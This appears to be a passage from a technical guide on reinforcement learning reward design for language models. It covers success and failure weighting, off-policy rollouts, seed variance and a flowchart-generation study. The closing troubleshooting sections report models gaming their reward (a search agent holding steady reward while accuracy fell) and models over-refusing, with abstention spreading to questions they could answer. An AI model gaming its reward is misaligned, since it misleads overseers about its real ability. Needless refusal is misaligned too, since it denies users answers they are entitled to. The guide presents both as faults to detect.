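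Yu and colleagues found that the failure-heavy setting was unstable. Of several runs with identical settings, one stayed stable while another collapsed after about step 78. The number of problems that the model failed in all eight attempts then fluctuated and eventually passed 110. They argue that when $C$ is negative, an update can make a likely wrong answer even more likely, because the second term in the formula outweighs the answer's penalty. That can happen in a single group if a likely answer appears only once. On average, though, updates still make every wrong answer less likely, since a likely answer usually appears several times and is penalized each time. Their explanation therefore covers only batches in which a likely wrong answer happens to appear unusually few times.

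Their remedy, A-GRAE, multiplies the advantages of right answers by the share of right answers in the batch. When 30% are right, each success gets 0.3 of its usual weight, and this fraction approaches 1 as the model improves. On its own, this change raised GRPO's pass@256 from 95.0% to 97.0% on MATH and from 46.7% to 60.0% on AIME 2025, a gain of four problems. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 1.1 and 0.7 percentage points, respectively. The full method also shifts emphasis from easy to hard prompts during training. It improved results for DeepSeek-R1-7B and for a model that answers questions about diagrams and medical scans, but those tests don't separate the effects of the two changes.

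The paper lists Weighted-REINFORCE among its comparisons, but the scores on MATH and AIME 2025 are identical to Zhu and colleagues' at every number of attempts, so they don't count as an independent replication. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) separately supports the general pattern, finding that training on right answers sharpens reasoning the model already uses, while training on wrong ones encourages it to explore new paths.

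### Longer training on code

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues at Meta, 2026) sorts more than twenty update rules by how much total weight they give to successes and to failures. Some rules are lopsided in ways a designer could easily miss. MC-GRPO, for example, switches from training only on successes to training only on failures as the model passes 50% on a prompt. It uses the group's median reward as its baseline, and with rewards of 1 and 0, the median is 0 when most answers are wrong and 1 when most are right. Answers whose reward equals the baseline produce no update.

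The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B and the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model on 25,000 competitive programming problems. They kept GRPO's advantages for successes and divided those for failures by a number $\delta$, so $\delta=0.5$ doubles the failures' weight and $\delta=2$ halves it. They also adjusted the learning rate for each rule, so that the effect of a larger overall update would not be mistaken for the effect of a better balance between successes and failures.

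When successes had more weight, entropy collapsed. (One caption in the paper gives this condition as $\delta<1$, but it should be $\delta>1$.) The accompanying theory is weaker evidence than the measurements, because the sign of its key term implies that extra weight on successes would raise entropy.

When failures had more weight, entropy stayed high and the model learned quickly at first, but the reward later declined. The weight changes were also highly concentrated. At $\delta=0.3$, about 97% of the change in the 7B model was in the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. A single direction accounted for about 78% of the change in that layer. With balanced GRPO, under 10% of the change was in the output layer, and a single direction accounted for 62% of it.

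That direction mostly lowered the scores of tokens that don't belong in code, such as Chinese, Russian and Thai text. The researchers argue that correct solutions resemble one another while wrong ones fail in many different ways, so the penalties for wrong solutions largely cancel, except for the part they share. To test how much each model relied on the narrow change, they repeatedly moved its last four layers back towards their values before reinforcement learning. The failure-heavy model fell back to its starting accuracy, whereas the balanced one improved.

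The effect on test scores is smaller. The table gives results for the 7B model on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, and on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition that training did not cover.

| Weighting | LiveCodeBench, 1 attempt | LiveCodeBench, 100 attempts | AIME 2024, 1 attempt | AIME 2024, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GRPO) | 37.4 ± 2.4% | 62.5 ± 0.2% | 37.9 ± 5.2% | 81.4 ± 2.7% |
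| Failures doubled | 35.7 ± 2.0% | 60.5 ± 0.1% | 43.1 ± 4.6% | 79.2 ± 2.7% |
| Balanced, more weight on hard prompts | 40.3 ± 1.2% | 66.0 ± 0.9% | 41.8 ± 4.4% | 77.9 ± 1.7% |
| FADE | 40.7 ± 1.0% | 68.2 ± 1.2% | 44.5 ± 4.6% | 83.7 ± 5.0% |

Balanced weights clearly beat doubling the weight on failures only on LiveCodeBench at 100 attempts. On the other three measures, the two are within the stated spreads. Plain REINFORCE with no baseline did much worse, scoring 29.4% on LiveCodeBench with one attempt. The model solved about 30% of the training problems at the start, so most of that run's early updates were penalties.

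FADE, the paper's proposed method, begins with equal weights and adds weight to failures only when entropy falls below a target. If the target is 1.0 and entropy has dropped to 0.6, it divides the failures' advantages by 0.6, so they count 1.67 times as much. FADE also gives extra weight to hard prompts early in training, and judging by the table, most of its gain at one attempt on LiveCodeBench seems to come from this extra weight. With the 32B model, FADE scored 63.1% in one attempt and GRPO scored 62.0%, a difference smaller than either figure's spread.

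A narrow weight change may not be harmful in itself. With a higher entropy target of 1.3, FADE added weight to failures sooner, and a single direction accounted for 91% of the change in the output layer. Yet this version had the best single-attempt score of any 7B model on AIME 2025, at 31.3%, against 28.6% with the usual target. The larger model's change was less narrow, with one direction accounting for 45.6% of the change in its output layer, but it also trained with a milder $\delta$ of 0.8, so its size may not fully explain the difference.

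FADE and A-GRAE use opposite schedules. A-GRAE gives failures more weight at the start and moves towards equal weights, while FADE starts with equal weights and gives failures more weight later. But "early" refers to very different amounts of training in the two studies. Yu and colleagues made 20 passes over 7,500 problems in batches of 1,024, or about 150 batches, while Decugis and colleagues usually evaluated their models after around 20,000 updates. The model that Zhu and colleagues trained only on failures began to decline after hundreds of updates. Extra weight on failures has therefore worked best in short runs on mathematics, with models that already solve many of the problems. For a long run, it makes sense to start with equal weights and to monitor entropy and the number of problems that the model never solves.

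### Old rollouts favour successes

The case for penalties depends on fresh rollouts. Large training systems often use older rollouts, and some train on a fixed collection of responses. In both cases, success-only and failure-only training no longer produce the same average update.

With fresh rollouts, penalties for a wrong answer become rarer as the answer does. A wrong answer that falls to a probability of 1% appears in only one rollout in a hundred. In a fixed collection of rollouts, it appears as often as before, and each appearance lowers its logit by $1-\pi$ times the step size, which is almost the full step once the answer is rare. The effect of a reward, by contrast, fades as the answer approaches certainty. The logarithm of a probability cannot rise above zero but has no lower limit, so training on a fixed collection can push down an old failure forever.

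Old data may also lack the policy's current mistakes, which fresh rollouts would soon expose. Suppose the data contains the three answers from the first example in their original proportions of 60%, 30% and 10%. Since then, the policy has learned a new wrong answer. It now gives the old and new wrong answers 40% of the time each, and the right ones 15% and 5%. Penalising the old failures raises the other three logits in proportion to their current probabilities, so the new mistake gains most. If training continues on the same data, the policy ends up always making it. Rewarding the old successes instead lowers the logits of both wrong answers, and the policy settles at 75% and 25% on the two right ones.

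In 2025, Charles Arnal and colleagues studied how the choice of baseline affects this problem. With rewards of 1 and 0, training uses only successes if the baseline is 0 and only failures if it is 1. They proved that training on old data improves the policy if the baseline is below the average reward in the data, and concluded that off-policy training should emphasise successes. The next table shows where the three-answer policy would settle after unlimited training on the old collection, with no new mistakes and no correction for the data's age.

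| Baseline | Wrong answer | First right answer | Second right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| 0 (successes only) | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.4 (average reward in the data) | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Giving failures more weight makes the policy less varied when it trains on old data. Zhu and colleagues found the reverse with fresh rollouts. A slightly negative baseline keeps both right answers but leaves some probability on the wrong one.

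The same calculation translates other reward schemes. Rewards of +1 and −1 are equivalent to rewards of 1 and 0 with a baseline of 0.5 and a doubled step, so they meet Arnal and colleagues' condition only if more than half of the old answers are right. The +0.1 and −1 of Weighted-REINFORCE correspond to a baseline of 0.91, which would require more than 91% to be right. A scheme that works well on fresh rollouts could therefore fail on a stored collection. (Decugis and colleagues class Arnal's method as failure-heavy because they describe it with a baseline slightly above the average. Their results for it are not a test of the advice to favour successes on old data.)

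Another remedy keeps the failures but reduces their influence as the policy becomes less likely to repeat them. Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), which Nicolas Le Roux and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives every success its full weight. It multiplies the penalty for each failure by the ratio of the failure's current probability to its probability at sampling, capped at 1. If a wrong answer's probability has fallen from 60% to 6%, its penalty shrinks to a tenth. Applying the ratio to successes as well would be less useful, because a right answer that the policy has almost stopped giving would then receive hardly any reinforcement. In tests on school and competition mathematics, Le Roux and colleagues found that using failures this way worked better than discarding them.

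PPO's limits on the ratio give only partial protection. They stop the penalty once a wrong answer has fallen to 0.8 times its old probability, but they don't cap the penalty if the answer has become more likely. If it is now three times as likely as when it was sampled, its penalty counts three times as much. This is reasonable as a correction, but a few such failures can dominate a batch. Balanced Policy Optimization with Adaptive Clipping (BAPO), also from 2025, addresses this by moving both limits during training to keep successes and failures in balance. BAPO reports that failures otherwise dominated off-policy updates and could make the gradients explode. The method was tested on competition mathematics with models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

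A designer could log these ratios separately for right and wrong answers to see how outdated the data has effectively become. If nearly all the ratios are close to 1, the results from fresh rollouts are a fair guide. If many wrong answers have ratios far below 1, penalizing them further would correct little, and it is safer to shrink those penalties or collect new rollouts.

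## Testing whether the chosen rewards did what was intended

When training goes wrong, the cause may be the reward values, code that altered them, or an unlucky run. To tell these apart, a designer can predict the result, make a change that should have no effect, and then change one reward value at a time over several runs.

### Predicting the result

Suppose the rewards are +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. Before training, the model answers every question and is right 95%, 80% and 40% of the time on three equal-sized groups of questions. If its accuracy on each group stays the same, the best policy answers the first two groups and abstains on the third. The designer should then see about 58% correct answers, 8% wrong answers and 33% abstentions,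 compared with 72% correct and 28% wrong before training.

Answering everything averages −0.13, less than the 0 for always abstaining, so there is also a risk that the model will stop answering altogether.

It also helps to choose the measure of success in advance, because a designer who chooses it afterwards can often find one that favours their preferred scheme. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training on small budgets, compares several ways of stabilising a model. One had the highest held-out accuracy after 40 steps, while another reached the highest training reward within 100 steps.

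### Making a change that should do nothing

If the code standardises advantages, doubling every reward should not affect training. The quickest way to check this is to run the advantage function on made-up rewards and then on the same rewards doubled. The two sets of advantages should match almost exactly. If they don't, the code may be clipping the rewards or adding another term to them before it standardises.

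A fuller test trains the model both ways. Some systems can repeat a run exactly if it starts from the same seed, the number that determines its random choices. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) repeated six runs on a small simulated task and got identical weights each time. Language model runs are harder to repeat because, as Lambert notes, even the batch size can affect long responses. Two runs with equivalent rewards will then differ somewhat, so the effect of a reward change has to be larger than that difference to be detected.

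Another control is to assign rewards at random, so that they carry no information about which answers are right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards still raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems, and Llama and OLMo2 models trained the same way improved little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found a similar contrast between Qwen and Llama.

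One explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 55% of them, while Llama3.1-8B could complete 4%. That can't be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. The researchers trained one version of OLMo-2 sixteen times with random rewards on a fixed set of responses. Its accuracy rose by 4.5 points on average, but in the best run it rose from 13.5% to 80%. A designer who tested a new reward scheme only once and got a result like that would wrongly credit the scheme for the gain.

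### How many runs a comparison needs

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the final score between runs that differ only in their seed, and $\Delta$ the difference the designer wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each reward scheme needs about

$$n = \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs. In Verma's experiments, $\sigma$ was about 5 points, so detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 runs per scheme and detecting a 2-point difference takes 98. If $\sigma$ is 1 point, about four runs are enough for a 2-point difference, although the formula is slightly optimistic for such small numbers.

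Other studies report smaller spreads. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models on programming problems, the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7B model and at most 0.5 for a 32B model. *PRIOR* (2026) trained a 7B model to answer questions about images and found standard deviations of 0.19 and 1.08 points from two starting versions. But each figure comes from only three runs. If three runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 6 points.

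*CRAX* (2026) reports that in simulated control tasks, the margin of error averaged about 90% of the score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Further seeds helped little on most tasks. Five seeds per reward scheme is therefore a reasonable start, with more if the scores vary widely.

Whether a reward did what was intended can also depend on the measure. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared GRPO with a variant that gives rare correct solutions more credit, using three seeds. The variant scored higher than GRPO on pass@256 with all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points, but scored lower on pass@1 with two of them.

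Evaluation also adds noise. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine finished models 20 times each. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a model's score could vary by up to 15 points when only the seed changed, and by up to 8 points when only the hardware changed. They recommend at least ten evaluations on small benchmarks. By this standard, most of the models they tested that had been trained by reinforcement learning from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B were not significantly better than the original. Training did produce significant gains when it started from base models such as Qwen2.5-Math.

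Averaging over many answers reduces this noise. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), scores averaged over 32 answers per problem had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points on 30 AIME problems. However, repeated evaluation can't remove differences between training runs. In *Memory or a Clock?*, evaluation noise accounted for 16% of the variance between seeds for one network and 37% for another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that training caused about twice as much variation as sampling.

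The number of questions affects the precision of a score too. For a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 16 points with 36 questions and 4.4 with 500. One of Verma's models scored 66.7% on 36 trivia questions but 55.6% on 500. The test settings also have to match how people will use the model. Another of his models beat its starting version by 16.7 points when it always chose the most likely next token, but scored 23.6 points below it with extended reasoning switched on.

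If repeated training is too expensive, a designer can measure how much the score varies between the last few saved versions of a single run, as *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests. Verma objects that this doesn't measure the spread between runs. The measurement can still help a designer spot differences that are too small to trust, but it can't show that a difference would appear again with another seed.

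### What to record

The rate of each outcome is the first thing to measure, because schemes with the same average score can fail in different ways. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, two 32B models trained with different sets of tests had pass@1 scores of 61.7% and 61.6%, but they differed in how often their programs gave wrong output and how often they exceeded time or memory limits.

For a model that can abstain, the designer should also record accuracy by stated confidence. If the break-even confidence is 75%, the least confident answers the model still gives should be right about 75% of the time, so its overall accuracy should be above 75%.

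Entropy and pass@k show whether the policy is losing variety. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent fall in pass@5 or pass@10 after reinforcement learning, but that doesn't rule out a fall at larger k, so a designer who cares about success within hundreds of attempts has to measure pass@k at that size. Response length is most useful when recorded separately for right and wrong answers, along with the share of responses that reach the length limit.

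Under GRPO, standardising gives every group whose rewards differ an advantage spread of 1, so the log should also include the spread before division by the standard deviation. It should also include the share of groups with no difference in reward, with separate counts for all right, all wrong and all abstentions, because each calls for a different remedy. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) cautions that difficulty labels based on sampled success rates may not be reproducible. One group of wrong answers is therefore not a good reason to discard a prompt.

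### A penalty for invalid diagrams

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens without a penalty for invalid output. They trained two language models to turn written descriptions of business processes into flowcharts. A valid flowchart earned the average of three scores between 0 and 1: syntactic quality (whether it follows the rules of the notation), pragmatic quality (whether it is simple enough to read) and semantic quality (whether it matches a reference flowchart). An invalid flowchart earned −1 with the penalty and 0 without it. Both models learned from example flowcharts before reinforcement learning, which standardised rewards within groups of four outputs.

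Removing the penalty had no significant effect on any of the three scores for Llama 3.1 8B, but it changed all three for Qwen 2.5 14B. The table shows Qwen's results on 105 test descriptions, and the last two columns give the reward each policy would earn for those results under each reward scheme.

| Reward for invalid output in training | Syntactic | Pragmatic | Semantic | Valid outputs | Average reward if invalid earns −1 | Average reward if invalid earns 0 |
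|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 | 0.724 | 0.762 |
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.964 | 0.547 | 104 | 0.737 | 0.746 |

Without the penalty, Qwen produced nearly the same simple structure for every description, and its syntactic score had a standard deviation of only 0.002. Rombach and colleagues suggest that the penalty preserved variety because different processes need different structures to be valid. But the nearly identical flowcharts were valid for 104 of the 105 descriptions, more than the varied ones.

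The last two columns also show that the penalty did not make variety the better choice. The template gets a higher test reward than the varied policy when invalid outputs receive a penalty of 1, and a lower one when they are not penalized. In both cases, training reached the policy with the lower test reward. The penalty must have changed the path of training, unless the difference was due to chance.

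This could happen through standardising, since a larger penalty shrinks the gaps between the other outputs' advantages. If three valid flowcharts score 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 and a fourth is invalid, lowering the invalid one's reward from 0 to −1 cuts the gap in advantage between the best and worst valid flowcharts from 0.31 to 0.13. Smaller gaps like this may have slowed Qwen's drift towards the template.

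The effect of the penalty's size depends on the starting policy, because the size matters only in groups that contain both valid and invalid outputs. If every output in a group is valid, none receives the penalty, and if every output is invalid, they all receive it and it cancels out. With four outputs per group, about 4% of groups are mixed when the policy is valid 99% of the time, 68% when it is valid 75% of the time, and 4% when it is valid 1% of the time.

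Rombach and colleagues explain Llama's result by saying that it already produced few invalid outputs before reinforcement learning. Their own figures make that doubtful. At that stage, Llama produced valid flowcharts for only 36 of the 105 test descriptions, compared with 78 for Qwen. Llama may have done better on the training descriptions, which it had already seen with their correct flowcharts, but the paper doesn't report how often its outputs for those were valid.

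As a null test, the researchers also trained each model with two separately coded versions of the same penalised reward. Qwen's syntactic scores were 0.876 and 0.888, so the fall to 0.750 without the penalty is more than ten times the difference between equivalent rewards. Among models trained without the example flowcharts, removing the penalty also lowered Qwen's score, from 0.875 to 0.784. The effect on Qwen is therefore probably real, although each result comes from a single run.

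Llama scored 0.869 and 0.926 with the two equivalent rewards. That gap is about six times the change from removing the penalty, so the experiment can't show that the penalty makes no difference to Llama. Without the example flowcharts, the gap was larger, at 0.839 against 0.664. The paper's significance tests compare two trained models on the same descriptions, so they can show that the models differ but not that the rewards caused the difference.

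Models with similar starting scores can respond differently to the same reward. Mao and colleagues used the same reward for correct answers to train two versions of OLMo that both began at 3.5% accuracy. The best runs reached 8.5% for one version and 55% for the other. A designer who changes the starting model should therefore repeat the test.

### Matching symptoms to causes

Several faults can look alike in a training log. The checks in this table separate the likeliest causes.

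| Symptom | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Idling: the policy does little, or writes bland text | Penalties make attempts a bad bet, or attempts rarely earn different rewards | Score a do-nothing response and a typical attempt. If the attempt earns more, look at the share of groups with no difference in reward. |
| Refusing: the model abstains too often | The break-even confidence is too high for its ability, or refusal has spread from hard questions to easy ones | Make the model answer the questions it refused. Accuracy above the break-even confidence means that refusal has spread. |
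| Early quitting: episodes or responses end too soon | Continuing costs more than finishing earns, or a length limit cuts attempts off | Compare the returns for quitting and finishing, then count the attempts that reach the limit. |
| Sameness: outputs lose variety | Training has settled on one answer per prompt, or one template earns well on every prompt | Compare outputs to the same prompt, then to different prompts. A template also looks the same across prompts. |
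| Sudden collapse: performance drops after steady training | Updates are too large, or the rollouts are too old | Restart from the last good version with a smaller step size, then separately with fresh rollouts. |
| Rising score with falling quality | The policy exploits the reward, or the test uses a different prompt format | Have people or an independent checker judge training responses. If those are good, repeat the test in the training format. |

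Some metrics can give early warning of a sudden collapse. In Verma's runs, entropy, the spread of rewards and the size of the updates usually changed 30 to 100 steps before the reward did. One series of runs trained steadily for about 80 steps and then collapsed because the step size stayed at its maximum while entropy fell. Reducing the step size over time prevented the collapse.

The training reward may show no sign that the policy is exploiting it. One of Verma's search agents kept a steady reward of about 0.50 while its accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. A flat reward also doesn't always mean that learning has stopped. In his runs, the reward lagged behind the model's ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps, so changing the reward values after ten flat steps would have been premature.
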